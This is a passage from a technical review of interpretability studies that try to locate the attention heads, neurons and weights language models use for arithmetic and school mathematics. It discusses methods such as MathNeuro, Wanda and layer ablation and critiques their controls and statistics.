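| L15H14, L18H16 | Multiplication, division |
| L5H3 | Addition only |
| 12 other heads | Multiplication only |

Of the three heads that serve all four operations, L16H21 copies the first number to the last position, L2H2 copies the operator, and L15H13 copies the second number. Any calculation needs these inputs, so it makes sense that the operations share these heads. Having a separate head for each number may help the model keep track of their order, which it needs for subtraction and division.

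Subtraction shares four of its six heads with addition, a Jaccard overlap of 4/8, or 0.5. No head is unique to subtraction, because multiplication uses all six. The 13 heads identified for only one operation may not be exclusive to it, since a head that narrowly missed selection for another operation may still contribute to that operation.

Yu and Ananiadou's head ablations in Llama-7B test sharing more directly, because they cover all four operations. These are the accuracies on two-digit problems, in percent:

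| Operation | Full model | Without head 22 in layer 17 | Without head 19 in layer 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 96.8 | 42.9 | 92.5 |
| Subtraction | 94.4 | 72.3 | 93.2 |
| Multiplication | 56.6 | 50.5 | 51.3 |
| Division | 51.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |

The layer 17 head matters for both addition and subtraction, though more for addition. The layer 14 head matters mainly for division. No single head matters as much for multiplication, where disabling the most important one lowered accuracy by only about 11%. This is consistent with multiplication needing 20 heads in Llama3-8B, and suggests that it depends on many heads that each contribute a little.

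The overlap between operations is harder to judge at the level of neurons. Nikankin and colleagues compared the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation and found an average Jaccard overlap of 54% between pairs of operations. They call this relatively low and treat the four operations as having separate circuits. But two sets of this size with a 54% overlap share about 2,240 neurons, or 70% of each set. Random sets would have an overlap of less than 1%.

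Baeumel and colleagues, who ranked neurons by Fisher score rather than by their effect on the answer, found much less overlap in the same model. On average, their lists of the top 100 neurons in each layer for addition and for subtraction shared 19% of their neurons for the units digit, 9% for the tens and 20% for the hundreds.

These figures may be too low. For the tens digit in layer 15, the top-50 lists share two neurons, and so do the top-1,000 lists. Two random sets of 1,000 neurons from that layer would share about 70. Some lists probably contain far fewer neurons than their names suggest, which would reduce the percentages.

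Subtraction seems to be organised much like addition. When Baeumel and colleagues patched the units group in Llama 3 8B, they changed only the units digit in 49% of subtractions, about as often as in additions. The rates for the tens and hundreds, 19.5% and 51%, were lower than for addition. In OLMo 2 7B, the rates for subtraction were as high as those for addition or higher. The two operations could therefore work in the same way but use partly different neurons.

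Conversely, the same components can perform different computations for addition and subtraction. Quirke and colleagues copied the weights of an addition network into a larger network, then trained the larger one on both operations. In one such network, they counted 48 useful components that came from the addition network, treating each attention head or MLP at each token position as a separate component. After training, 42 of them contributed to addition, 40 to subtraction with positive results, and 29 to subtraction with negative results. Many had learned to compute the sum and both differences of a pair of digits.

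The network Quirke and colleagues studied represented carrying and borrowing along nearly perpendicular directions, but it used almost the same direction for borrowing in both kinds of subtraction. Their networks have only about 10 million weights, and they do not claim that large models work this way. The result is still a reason for caution about the overlap figures for Llama, because two operations can use the same component for different calculations.

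## MathNeuro: isolating the weights needed for school mathematics

MathNeuro, a method from Christ and colleagues, uses whole word problems to find the individual weights that a model needs to solve them. Most of the studies so far start instead from a small calculation and look for the heads, neurons or directions that carry it out. MathNeuro involves no theory of what the weights compute. It adapts a technique for shrinking models and follows earlier attempts to find the weights or neurons behind other skills.

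### Grafting, Wanda and LAPE

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for the weights that hold what a model learns from fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model with roughly 100 million weights, on 13 language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. They then combined the models from before and after fine-tuning into a hybrid, which they call a graft:

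grafted weight = m × fine-tuned weight + (1 − m) × pretrained weight

Here m is 1 for weights in a chosen region and 0 for all others. If fine-tuning changed a weight from 0.30 to 0.35, the graft uses 0.35 if the weight is in the region and 0.30 if it isn't. To choose the region, the researchers started with the weights that had changed most, then adjusted the selection by gradient descent to make the graft better at the task.

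Fewer than 8,500 weights, about 0.01% of the model, were enough. On single-sentence tasks, the fine-tuned models averaged 92.0% and the grafted models 91.3%. On sentence-pair tasks, they averaged 84.3% and 80.9%. When the researchers fine-tuned one model on eight tasks at once, the regions for different tasks hardly overlapped, and grafting one task's region helped mainly with that task and closely related ones. *Localize-and-Stitch* (2024) describes a later method that explicitly penalizes large regions and performs similarly on language tasks.

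These few thousand weights can't do the tasks by themselves. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the weights outside the region to zero, instead of to their pretrained values, the model failed even if the region contained 90% of its weights. They located the small change that turns a general model into, say, one that classifies reviews. Whether such a small region exists depends on the training. With AdamW, a popular training algorithm, they found one for a single task only if they penalised changes to the weights during fine-tuning.

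Grafting needs a fine-tuned copy of the model and a lot of computation, and it finds only what fine-tuning added. Wanda is much cheaper, and it works on a model as it is. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, developed it to make models smaller by deleting weights, which is known as pruning. The obvious approach is to delete the smallest weights, but a small weight matters if its input is large. Suppose a neuron computes 0.1 × 20 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. Deleting the smaller weight changes the result by 2, while deleting the larger one changes it by only 0.5. Wanda therefore gives each weight this score:

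score = |W| × ‖X‖

|W| is the size of the weight without its sign. ‖X‖ is the norm of its input, which is the square root of the sum of the squared values over all tokens. An input that is 3 on one token and −4 on another has a norm of √(9 + 16) = 5. The score equals the change in the neuron's weighted sum, combined over all the tokens, that would result from deleting only that weight. It doesn't measure whether this change would affect the model's answer.

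Sun and colleagues deleted the half of each neuron's weights with the lowest scores. LLaMA-7B's average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.2%, compared with 46.9% when they chose the weights by size alone. LLaMA-2-70B's fell only from 67.1% to 67.0%. Inputs matter so much partly because in large models a few entries of the residual stream are about 100 times larger than the rest, and setting those entries to zero does serious damage.

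LAPE, which stands for language activation probability entropy, ranks whole neurons. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, used it to find the neurons that a model needs for a particular language. For each neuron, they measured how often its activation is above zero in each language, then rescaled these frequencies into shares p that add up to 1. The entropy of the shares is low when a neuron is active mainly in one or two languages:

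entropy = −Σ p × log p

A neuron active on 60% of French tokens, 10% of Chinese ones and 10% of Spanish ones has shares of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, and an entropy of 0.74. If it were equally active in all three languages, its entropy would be 1.10. Tang and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, leaving out those rarely active in any language. They switched off the Chinese neurons in LLaMA-2-70B and had GPT-4 grade the model's answers from 1 to 10. The grade for Chinese answers fell from 4.30 to 2.46, while switching off random neurons lowered it only to 4.18.

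### Scoring and subtracting

Christ and colleagues use Wanda's score for the opposite purpose. Sun and colleagues looked for the weights with the lowest scores, which a model can do without, while MathNeuro looks for those with the highest. Many of these are important for any kind of text, so the method also subtracts the ones that matter for something other than mathematics. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on a set of mathematics problems. For each problem, multiply the size of every weight in the attention heads and MLP blocks by the norm of its input, and add up these scores over all the problems.
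2. Do the same with a comparison text, such as reading-comprehension questions.
3. In each layer, list the K% of weights with the highest scores on mathematics and the K% with the highest scores on the comparison text.
4. Cross out every weight in the mathematics list that is also in the comparison list.

The remaining weights are the math-specific ones. The procedure uses only forward passes, so it needs no gradients and no fine-tuned copy of the model.

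As an example, take a layer with four weights and set K to 50%, so that each list contains two of them:

| Weight | Input norm, mathematics | Input norm, reading | Score, mathematics | Score, reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 3 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The mathematics list contains the weights 0.4 and 0.8, and the reading list contains 0.8 and 0.5. The method removes 0.8 because it is on both lists, which leaves only 0.4. If that weight had been 0.6, it would have scored even higher on mathematics, but it would also have entered the reading list and been removed. A weight can therefore be needed for mathematics without being specific to it.

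Only the input norms differ between the two kinds of text. In a layer of Llama 3.2 1B, each of the 2,048 entries of the residual stream feeds thousands of weights. If one entry is three times as active on mathematics problems as on reading questions, all the weights it feeds score three times as high on mathematics. MathNeuro therefore compares how active the inputs are, and the sizes of the weights determine which weights cross the cut-off. The score does not depend on whether the model gets the problem right. A weight that mainly handles digits or dollar signs, which are common in school word problems, could pass the test as easily as one that helps to plan a solution.

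The set of math-specific weights also depends on K, because a larger K lengthens both lists. A weight that is math-specific when K is 5% can drop out at 15% if it has entered the comparison list by then, so the set for a larger K doesn't necessarily contain the set for a smaller K. At 100%, both lists would contain every weight, so no weight would be math-specific.

### Deleting the weights

Christ and colleagues tested MathNeuro on five models with about 1 to 8 billion weights: Phi 1.5 and the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used GSM8K as the math dataset and compared it with either MMLU or RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions from exams. They scored the weights on 500 samples from each dataset, set the math-specific weights to zero and tested the model on 200 GSM8K questions, with eight solved examples in the prompt.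 They repeated this five times with different samples.

The deletion wiped out the models' ability to solve GSM8K problems. In most cases, it lowered their RACE and MMLU scores about as much as deleting the same number of random weights did. Deleting the top weights for mathematics without the subtraction, which Christ and colleagues call the Wanda baseline, also wiped out GSM8K performance, but RACE and MMLU scores collapsed too.

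This is good evidence that the subtraction works, but the two methods don't delete the same number of weights. In Llama 3.2 1B, where K was 15%, the Wanda baseline deletes 15% of the weights in every layer and MathNeuro deletes only a fraction of those. Many of the weights that the subtraction keeps are important for all text, probably including those that take input from the unusually large entries of the residual stream. A model would be unlikely to work without them.

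The random baseline deletes as many weights as MathNeuro does, but it is a weak control. Most randomly chosen weights have low scores, so deleting them changes little, whereas MathNeuro's weights all have high scores on mathematics. A stricter control, which none of the three baselines provides, would reverse the subtraction and delete the weights that are important for reading but not for mathematics. If that also ruined GSM8K performance, the math-specific weights would be less specific to mathematics than they seem, since deleting any important weights may disrupt a solution with many steps.

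The third baseline is LAPE, which Christ and colleagues apply to GSM8K, RACE and MMLU instead of different languages. They report that it fails to find neurons that matter for mathematics, but its results are hard to interpret. In one version of their paper, switching off LAPE's neurons in Llama 3.2 1B raises the GSM8K score, while in a longer version the effect resembles MathNeuro's. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies LAPE to programming languages, warns that the method depends heavily on its thresholds, and Christ and colleagues used the default settings. LAPE also counts only how often a neuron is active, which may reveal little when all the texts are in English.

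The damage to mathematics doesn't seem to be specific to GSM8K. Christ and colleagues repeated the experiment with mathematics samples from MATH, a dataset of harder, competition-style problems. With the same K for each model, deleting the math-specific weights again removed almost all of the model's performance on MATH and left its performance on RACE and MMLU largely intact.

Christ and colleagues also tested how deleting the weights they had found with GSM8K affected eight tasks not used in the search. These included MATH, a second set of grade-school problems called EGSM, and ordinary text from Wikipedia. They regard the results as further support for their method. Scores on MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogues, stayed the same whatever the researchers deleted, probably because the models were guessing from the start, so that task provides no evidence about the method. On the Wikipedia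 text, the Wanda baseline made the model's predictions so much worse that the researchers left it out of the plots.

Some of the questions in MMLU, which serves as a comparison text, are about mathematics, so subtracting the weights that matter for MMLU may also remove some that matter for GSM8K. Christ and colleagues reply that most of MMLU has nothing to do with mathematics, and similar results with RACE suggest that the problem isn't serious.

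### Strengthening them slightly

Christ and colleagues also tested whether enlarging the math-specific weights, rather than deleting them, would improve math performance. They multiplied the weights by 1.1 in the four smaller models and by 1.01 in Llama 3.1 8B. GSM8K accuracy rose by 3 to 6 percentage points, while scores on RACE and MMLU hardly changed. They also report the gains as increases of 4% to 17% over each model's original score. For a model that solves 35% of the problems, a 17% increase is about 6 points, or 12 of the 200 questions.

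With MATH, scores rose by 5% to 35% of their original values. Christ and colleagues describe these gains as small, so the larger percentages presumably reflect lower starting scores. The best factors were also closer to 1, and factors above 1.05 either didn't help or did harm.

For both deleting and scaling, Christ and colleagues tried eight values of K from 0.01% to 15%. For the scaling experiments, they also searched for the best factor. They then reported the settings that worked best:

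| Model | K for deleting | K and factor for scaling, GSM8K | K and factor for scaling, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 1.5 | 5% | 0.1% or 0.01%, × 1.1 | 15%, × 1.025 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15% | 5%, × 1.1 | 0.5%, × 1.025 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 5%, × 1.1 | 0.5%, × 1.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.5% or 1% | 5%, × 1.1 | 10%, × 1.025 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 0.5%, × 1.01 | 2.5%, × 1.01 |

Choosing K in this way matters little for the main deletion result, because chance can't explain the loss of nearly all correct answers, but it matters much more for gains of 3 to 6 points. A model that can solve 35% of GSM8K problems will often score three or four points higher or lower than that on a random set of 200. Testing the original and altered models on the same questions removes some of this noise, but picking the best of eight settings on those questions favours settings that scored well by chance. The five repeats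 don't correct for this, because they vary the samples used to find the weights, not the test questions.

The best settings also look somewhat arbitrary. In Phi 1.5, the best K is at most 0.1% for GSM8K but 15% for MATH. If one fixed set of weights improved a model's mathematics, the best values would probably be closer together. *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (Shomali, Victor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in four languages and gives the results for every K. The increases for Llama 3.2 1B in English ranged from 0% to 9.7%.

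Some of the improvement is probably real, since every factor in Christ and colleagues' search raised GSM8K scores. But scaling random weights also helped some of the models, though less consistently. In Llama 3.1 8B, the intervention increases fewer than 0.5% of the weights in each layer by 1%. Either the model is very sensitive to these weights or chance accounts for part of the gain.

A higher score doesn't always mean better reasoning, either. In one problem, Mike and Johnson share a profit in the ratio 2:5. Johnson gets $2,500, and Mike spends $200 of his share on a shirt. Mike's share is $1,000, so he has $800 left. Before scaling, Llama 3.2 1B answered 2/7. After scaling, it answered $800, but its solution contains two mistakes that cancel out. It applied Mike's fraction to Johnson's money and wrote 2/7 = 2500/x, which gives a total profit of $8,750, but then solved the equation incorrectly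 and got $3,500, the true total. The scoring program checks only the final answer, so this counts as an improvement.

The result for the same problem also changed when the researchers used RACE instead of MMLU as the comparison text. The scaled model then calculated 2/7 of $2,500 as $142.86, when the correct answer is about $714, so scaling had not made its arithmetic reliable.

### How many samples, how many weights and where

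MathNeuro works to some extent even with one GSM8K problem and one comparison item. Deleting the weights found this way still damaged mathematics far more selectively than the Wanda baseline did, but performance on RACE and especially MMLU suffered more than with 500 samples. Two single samples differ in many accidental ways, so more weights remain after the subtraction, including some that other tasks need. Scaling the weights gave gains similar to or somewhat smaller than those with 500 samples.

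Christ and colleagues' results seem to be evidence against their suggestion that one-sample searches could be useful for studying a specific mathematical operation. A single word problem might require only an addition and a multiplication. If the weights found with it affect performance on GSM8K as a whole, many of them probably do something that all the problems have in common, such as handling numbers or writing out steps. A search for the weights behind division would need a comparison text that contains mathematics but no division.

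Christ and colleagues ran the search twice on Llama 3.2 1B with different random samples. With 100 samples or more, about 95% or more of the math-specific weights were the same both times. They take this as a sign that a consistent subset of weights is responsible for mathematical reasoning.

The overlap shows that MathNeuro measures something reliably, but it doesn't show what MathNeuro measures. The sizes of the weights are identical in both runs, and the input norms become stable when summed over hundreds of samples. Comparing recipes with news reports would probably also give a stable set of weights, whether or not cooking is a separate skill inside the model.

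When K was 15%, the math-specific weights made up 1.51% of Llama 3.2 1B with MMLU as the comparison text and 1.84% with RACE, or roughly 20 million weights. More than four-fifths of the top weights for mathematics were therefore also top weights for the comparison text. Christ and colleagues describe the math-specific weights as responsible for nearly all of the model's mathematical performance, but the experiment supports only part of that description. It shows that the weights are largely necessary, because the model fails without them. It doesn't show that they are sufficient, because the researchers didn't test what the model could do with these weights alone. Panigrahi and colleagues' experience with a region of 90% suggests that it would do nothing useful.

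Christ and colleagues also counted the math-specific weights in each of the model's 16 layers. The counts were roughly equal, so the researchers conclude that mathematical reasoning is probably distributed throughout the model.

The even spread across layers results partly from the method, which selects the top K% of weights in each layer separately. A layer of Llama 3.2 1B has about 60 million weights, so with K at 15%, every layer puts 9 million of them on the mathematics list, even if it contributes nothing to mathematics. Layers can differ only in how many of those weights the subtraction removes. The even spread therefore shows that the mathematics and comparison lists overlap to a similar extent in every layer, but not that every layer is equally important for solving the problems. Ranking the weights across the whole model would avoid the quota but create a different bias, because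 activations differ in scale between layers. Deleting the math-specific weights in one layer at a time and comparing the losses would test each layer's importance more directly.

For the same reason, the even spread doesn't conflict with the earlier findings that the results of sums form in the middle and later MLPs. Even if all of a model's arithmetic happened in three layers, MathNeuro would still select weights from the other 13.

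### What the altered model writes

Christ and colleagues also show some of Llama 3.2 1B's answers from before and after they deleted its math-specific weights. In one problem, Betty has half the money for a $100 wallet, her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. The original model correctly calculated that she has $50 + $15 + $30 = $95 and needs $5 more.

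With RACE as the comparison text, the altered model first restated the price of the wallet and the $15 from Betty's parents. It wrote that her grandparents gave her $2, then repeated sentences about gifts of $15 until the output ended. With MMLU, the model wrote several times that the grandparents gave "$15 twice as much as her parents", and once stated the result as $15.

That last statement could be a failed multiplication, but the model may never have tried to multiply. It didn't write down a calculation in either answer. It lost the ability to produce a usable chain of thought, which is enough to bring its GSM8K score to zero, but it might still be able to add 50 and 15.

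The comparison tasks, RACE and MMLU, are multiple-choice tests, so a model can do well on them by preferring the right option, without writing a long answer. GSM8K therefore differs from them both in subject and in how much text the model has to produce. If the deletion had only made the model worse at writing long texts, its GSM8K score would have collapsed while its RACE and MMLU scores stayed up.

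The printed answers suggest that the damage is narrower than that. When Christ and colleagues gave the altered model a medical question from MMLU, it still wrote a fluent paragraph supporting its diagnosis, so the deletion didn't destroy its ability to write at length. But this is only one question, and a paragraph about a diagnosis doesn't require the model to take a number from one sentence and use it in the next. A better comparison would be a task without numbers in which each written step depends on the one before, such as a logic puzzle.

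An even simpler test would be to ask the altered model for 50 + 15, which would show directly whether it can still add.

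## What the isolated weights do, and other maps of mathematical skill

Christ and colleagues left open whether a model that has lost its math-specific weights can still add. Shomali and colleagues repeated the experiment in English, German, French and Hindi, and some of the answers they printed suggest that such a model often can't. On a problem about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day, Llama 3.2 1B correctly worked out before the deletion that 16 − 3 = 13, 13 − 4 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18. Afterwards, it wrote that 4 − 3 = 2 and 16 − 3 = 8, and on a French problem about sprints, it wrote that 3 + 3 = 5.

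The deletion also damaged the model's choice of which calculations to do. The egg problem does not call for 4 − 3, and the sprint problem does call for 3 × 3, which the original model had written. These are only a few selected answers, but in them the model lost more than the ability to set out steps.

### The same search in four languages

Shomali and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, using machine translations of the datasets. Before using MMLU as a comparison text, they removed its mathematics questions and other quantitative subjects, which answers one objection to the original study. The table shows how deleting the weights changed the English scores, as a percentage of each model's original score, with RACE as the comparison text:

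| K | Llama 1B, GSM8K | Llama 1B, RACE | Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | Qwen3 4B, RACE | Llama 8B, GSM8K | Llama 8B, RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | −7.9 | +1.6 | +19.3 | −0.7 | +0.3 | +1.8 |
| 0.01% | −25.0 | −0.5 | +1.4 | −2.7 | −15.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.1% | −81.5 | −0.8 | −12.2 | −3.6 | −66.3 | −2.9 |
| 1% | −96.2 | −2.1 | −97.3 | −2.9 | −98.0 | −4.7 |
| 5% | −93.5 | −20.1 | −97.6 | −3.6 | −98.4 | −2.0 |

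For the 1B model, a K of 1% was enough, whereas Christ and colleagues used 15%. Raw score changes on the comparison tests understate the damage, because guessing alone gets about 25% on a four-option test. The 1B model scores only 37.9% on RACE, so it could lose only about 13 points before reaching chance. With MMLU as the comparison text and the same K of 1%, its MMLU score fell from 45.8% to about 40.2%, a loss of more than a quarter of its lead over guessing.

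English had the most math-specific weights in every model, followed by German and French, then Hindi. The models' GSM8K scores follow roughly the same order, and Shomali and colleagues suggest that the models have a more distributed and resilient circuit for mathematics in English. The counts are weak evidence for that because the list of top weights is equally long in every language, so the number left after the subtraction depends only on how much the mathematics list differs from the reading list. Hindi may have fewer because Hindi script activates many of the same inputs regardless of topic.

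Shomali and colleagues also measured the Jaccard overlap between the languages' math-specific weights in each layer. It was highest in the middle layers, lower towards the end, and clearly above chance everywhere except in the first and last few layers. German and French overlapped most. English and Hindi overlapped less than German and Hindi did, but this may be due to differences in how many math-specific weights each language has. If Hindi had 50, German 60 and English 100, and Hindi shared 30 with each, the overlap would be 30/80 = 0.38 with German and 30/120 = 0.25 with English.

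The peak in the middle layers would make sense if these weights did calculations that don't depend on the language, or if they mostly handled numerals. Numerals and equations look the same in all four versions of GSM8K, and the researchers took care to preserve the mathematical expressions in translation.

To test whether a few of the selected weights account for most of the effect, the researchers deleted random subsets of them, with three draws at each subset size. The loss grew almost linearly with the share of weights deleted and depended little on which ones were deleted. They conclude that the effect depends on the weights collectively.

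This rules out a handful of decisive weights, because a random half would sometimes contain them and sometimes not. But it doesn't show that all the selected weights matter. If 1,000 out of 100,000 mattered equally and the rest did nothing, a random half would nearly always contain about 500 of the 1,000, and the results would look the same.

### Better sums and a better format

Shomali and colleagues enlarged the weights slightly and saw gains mainly in Llama 3.2 1B. The largest relative gain was 16.2%, in French, but this was only about 3 percentage points, or 6 of the 200 questions. In Hindi, scaling often lowered the score. The researchers read the answers that scaling had corrected and concluded that, in all four languages, it had mostly fixed calculation errors and left the reasoning largely unchanged.

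In one English problem, a customer buys donuts, cupcakes and cheesecakes for $204, $160 and $330. The model gave the total as $734 before scaling and the correct $694 after scaling, and every earlier step was identical. In a Hindi problem, the model divided 17 by 8.50 and got 1.96 before scaling and 2 after.

The other two printed examples fit the conclusion less well. In the French one, Peter has $42 and spends $14 on each visit to the cinema. The original model subtracted 14 from 42 and said that he could go 28 times, while the scaled model changed the plan and divided, getting 3. In the German one, the scaled model miscalculated two of the three numbers it had to average but still stated the correct average. Shomali and colleagues don't report how many corrections were of each kind, so "mostly" is based on their reading of the answers.

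Formatting explains the odd result for Qwen3 4B in the table. Deleting about 16,000 of its 4 billion weights raised its English GSM8K score by 19.3%, from 73.5% to about 88%. That score counts an answer only if it is in the expected form, such as "The answer is 595." A more flexible score, which accepts other formats by searching the output for a number, rose by only 4.7%.

In a problem about a treasure chest, the original model found the right total of 595 gems, but it wrote a long solution with numbered steps and ended it in the wrong format. After the deletion, the model copied the short style of the solved examples in the prompt and got credit. The researchers also saw some corrected arithmetic, and shorter solutions that were less likely to hit the length limit.

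The improvement was not consistent across settings. With MMLU as the comparison text, the same K raised the strict score by 8.8% but lowered the flexible score by 13.3%. With RACE, an even smaller K lowered the strict score by 21.8%. A few thousand weights can evidently raise or lower a GSM8K score by many points, partly by changing how the model presents its answers.

A search on GSM8K may therefore have found some of the weights that models use for arithmetic, along with others that affect formatting. MathNeuro cannot separate the two, because GSM8K differs from a reading test in its numerals and layout as well as in the reasoning it requires. If a large share of the weights it found are used for arithmetic, then the weights behind "overall math performance" overlap more with the components behind bare sums than Christ and colleagues' related-work section implies.

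### When the plan survives and the sum fails

Two studies also damaged calculation by removing quite different parts of a model. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) set all the weights in one layer to zero, tested the model, restored the layer and moved on to the next. They tested the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, along with three versions of each that had received different kinds of further training.

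Removing layer 23 from Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 from Llama, cut accuracy on GSM8K and MATH by 60% to 80%. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the largest drops were only 10% to 30%. Without the very first layers, the models could not write coherent text. The critical layers were the same in nearly all versions of the models and at every difficulty level, so Nepal and colleagues conclude that pre-training establishes which layers are critical and later training builds on them.

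They describe these layers as critical for mathematical reasoning, but the sample answers suggest a narrower role in calculation. In one problem, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes and needs to read 120 pages. Without layer 23, Qwen correctly worked out that she reads 0.4 pages per minute and that it had to divide 120 by 0.4, but it gave the result as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama also set up the problem correctly, but it wrote that 20/8 is 4 and that 480/60 is 96.

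The locations fit this reading. In the closely related Llama-3-8B, Mamidanna and colleagues found that layers 15 and 16 bring the numbers in a sum to the last position. Feucht and colleagues' 28 addition neurons are in the MLP of layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. Nepal and colleagues used the same model and found that removing layer 18's attention heads had little effect, while removing its MLP did about as much damage as removing the whole layer. They did not remove individual neurons, so it is unknown how much of this damage comes from losing those 28.

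The contrast with factual recall is probably smaller than it appears from the percentages. A TriviaQA question needs one fact, but a word problem needs several correct calculations in a row. If a model gets each calculation right 98% of the time, it gets three in a row right 94% of the time. If removing a layer lowers its accuracy on each calculation to 60%, it gets three in a row right only 22% of the time, a drop of 72 points. An equally severe loss of factual recall would lower the TriviaQA score by only 38 points.

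Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, started from a different problem, which was how to stop a model from reciting its training data. They split the MLP's weight matrices into components, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. They then estimated how much the model's predictions depend on each component across about 20 million tokens of ordinary text:

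curvature = average squared input along the first direction × average squared gradient along the second

The gradient measures how much the model's error changes when the output moves in that direction. The curvature is the product of the two averages, so averages of 4 and 0.5 give a curvature of 2. Averages of 0.1 and 0.2 give 0.02, and few texts use the component much. A memorised passage depends heavily on a few components, but these differ between passages, so their curvature is low on average.

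In layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, the researchers kept the components with the highest curvature, up to 60% of the total, and deleted the rest from two of the three MLP matrices. For comparison, they used BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that learns which weights to remove from examples of memorised text. The scores are percentages:

| Task | Original | Low-curvature components deleted | BalancedSubnet |
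|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| GSM8K | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 23.4 | 15.8 | 22.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, computer science | 26.1 | 26.3 | 25.1 |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 | 56.8 |

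On the main benchmarks, the edited model performed at 95% to 106% of its original level on logic, 74% to 86% on recalling facts from memory, and only 66% to 74% on mathematics.

The logic tasks are a useful control that the MathNeuro experiments lack. To evaluate a Boolean expression, the model writes out steps that depend on one another, as in GSM8K, but without numbers. The edit didn't harm that ability, so a general failure to write long solutions can't explain the drop on GSM8K. The higher Boolean score may not mean better logic, though, because in the one corrected answer that Merullo and colleagues print, the model reaches the right result through a faulty derivation.

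One GSM8K problem shows the same pattern as Joy's reading. Three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model's answer matched the original's word for word up to 20 + 80 + 160, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues note that not all answers stayed this close to the originals.

Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorised its arithmetic, because a precise calculation that few texts require would also have low curvature. The BalancedSubnet column supports their caution, because that method removed nearly as much of the memorised training text but lowered the GSM8K score by only 6.5 points. But it worked less well on memorised quotations that it hadn't been trained on, so the two edits are not equivalent.

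### Neurons shared with code

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, looked for MLP neurons that specialise in one kind of text. They compared English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, and gave each neuron a share for each kind:

share = average activation on that kind of text / sum of its averages on all four

A neuron with no preference has a share of 0.25 for each. The researchers took the 2% of neurons with the highest share for code, set them to zero and tested the model on 150 GSM8K problems. They did the same for the other three kinds of text and for a random 2%. These are the percentages of problems solved:

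| Neurons set to zero | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Removing the code neurons lowered mathematics scores by 17, 24 and 16 points more than removing random neurons did. Chance affects these figures, since removing random neurons from Qwen appeared to improve its score by 5 points. Compared with the unaltered Qwen, removing the code neurons lowered the score by only 12 points. In Llama, removing the English or Chinese neurons also lowered the score by 10 points or more, so the effect there is not exclusive to code.

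Still, disabling the code neurons did the most damage in all three models. The Spanish and Chinese neurons are also a stricter control than randomly chosen neurons, because they too have a specialised function that the model needs.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning relies on the code neurons. Mathematics and code may draw on a common skill, such as tracking a quantity through a series of steps. But the comparison included no mathematics text, and code was the only one of the four kinds of text full of digits, operators and equals signs, so a neuron that responds to "=" in any setting would have counted as a code neuron. The study reports only scores, so it is unclear whether the altered models planned badly or calculated badly.

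The same method found no specialised neurons for school subjects. On questions from quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and elementary science, none of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had a share above 0.6 for any subject, whereas about 1% did for the four kinds of text. A linear probe could still tell the subjects apart with over 85% accuracy. The lack of specialised neurons may help explain why LAPE, which also ranks neurons by how they respond to different texts, did so poorly in Christ and colleagues' comparison.

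### What training for reasoning changes

Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, hypothesise that the output projection, the matrix at the end of each attention block, is the most important module for reasoning, and perhaps the only one responsible for it. This matrix combines what the attention heads have collected and adds it to the residual stream.

Shao and Wu began by comparing ordinary models with versions that had received further training on long, worked-out solutions. In models with 7 billion weights or more, the output projections had changed more than any other type of matrix. They then moved the output projections from a further-trained 1.5B model into its ordinary counterpart. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, the ordinary model solved 2, the further-trained one 7 and the hybrid 6. Hybrids with other matrices from the further-trained model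 solved none. But the gain was only four problems, and it disappeared when they repeated the swap with 7B models.

For larger models, they turned to fine-tuning and froze most of the weights. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in percent:

| Parts trained | Weights trained | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.7 | 83.6 |
| Token vectors and final matrix | 1.5 billion | 20.0 | 75.6 |
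| The same, plus output projections | 3.2 billion | 36.7 | 89.0 |
| The same, plus the other attention matrices | 5.6 billion | 30.0 | 88.6 |
| Everything | 32.8 billion | 36.7 | 90.6 |

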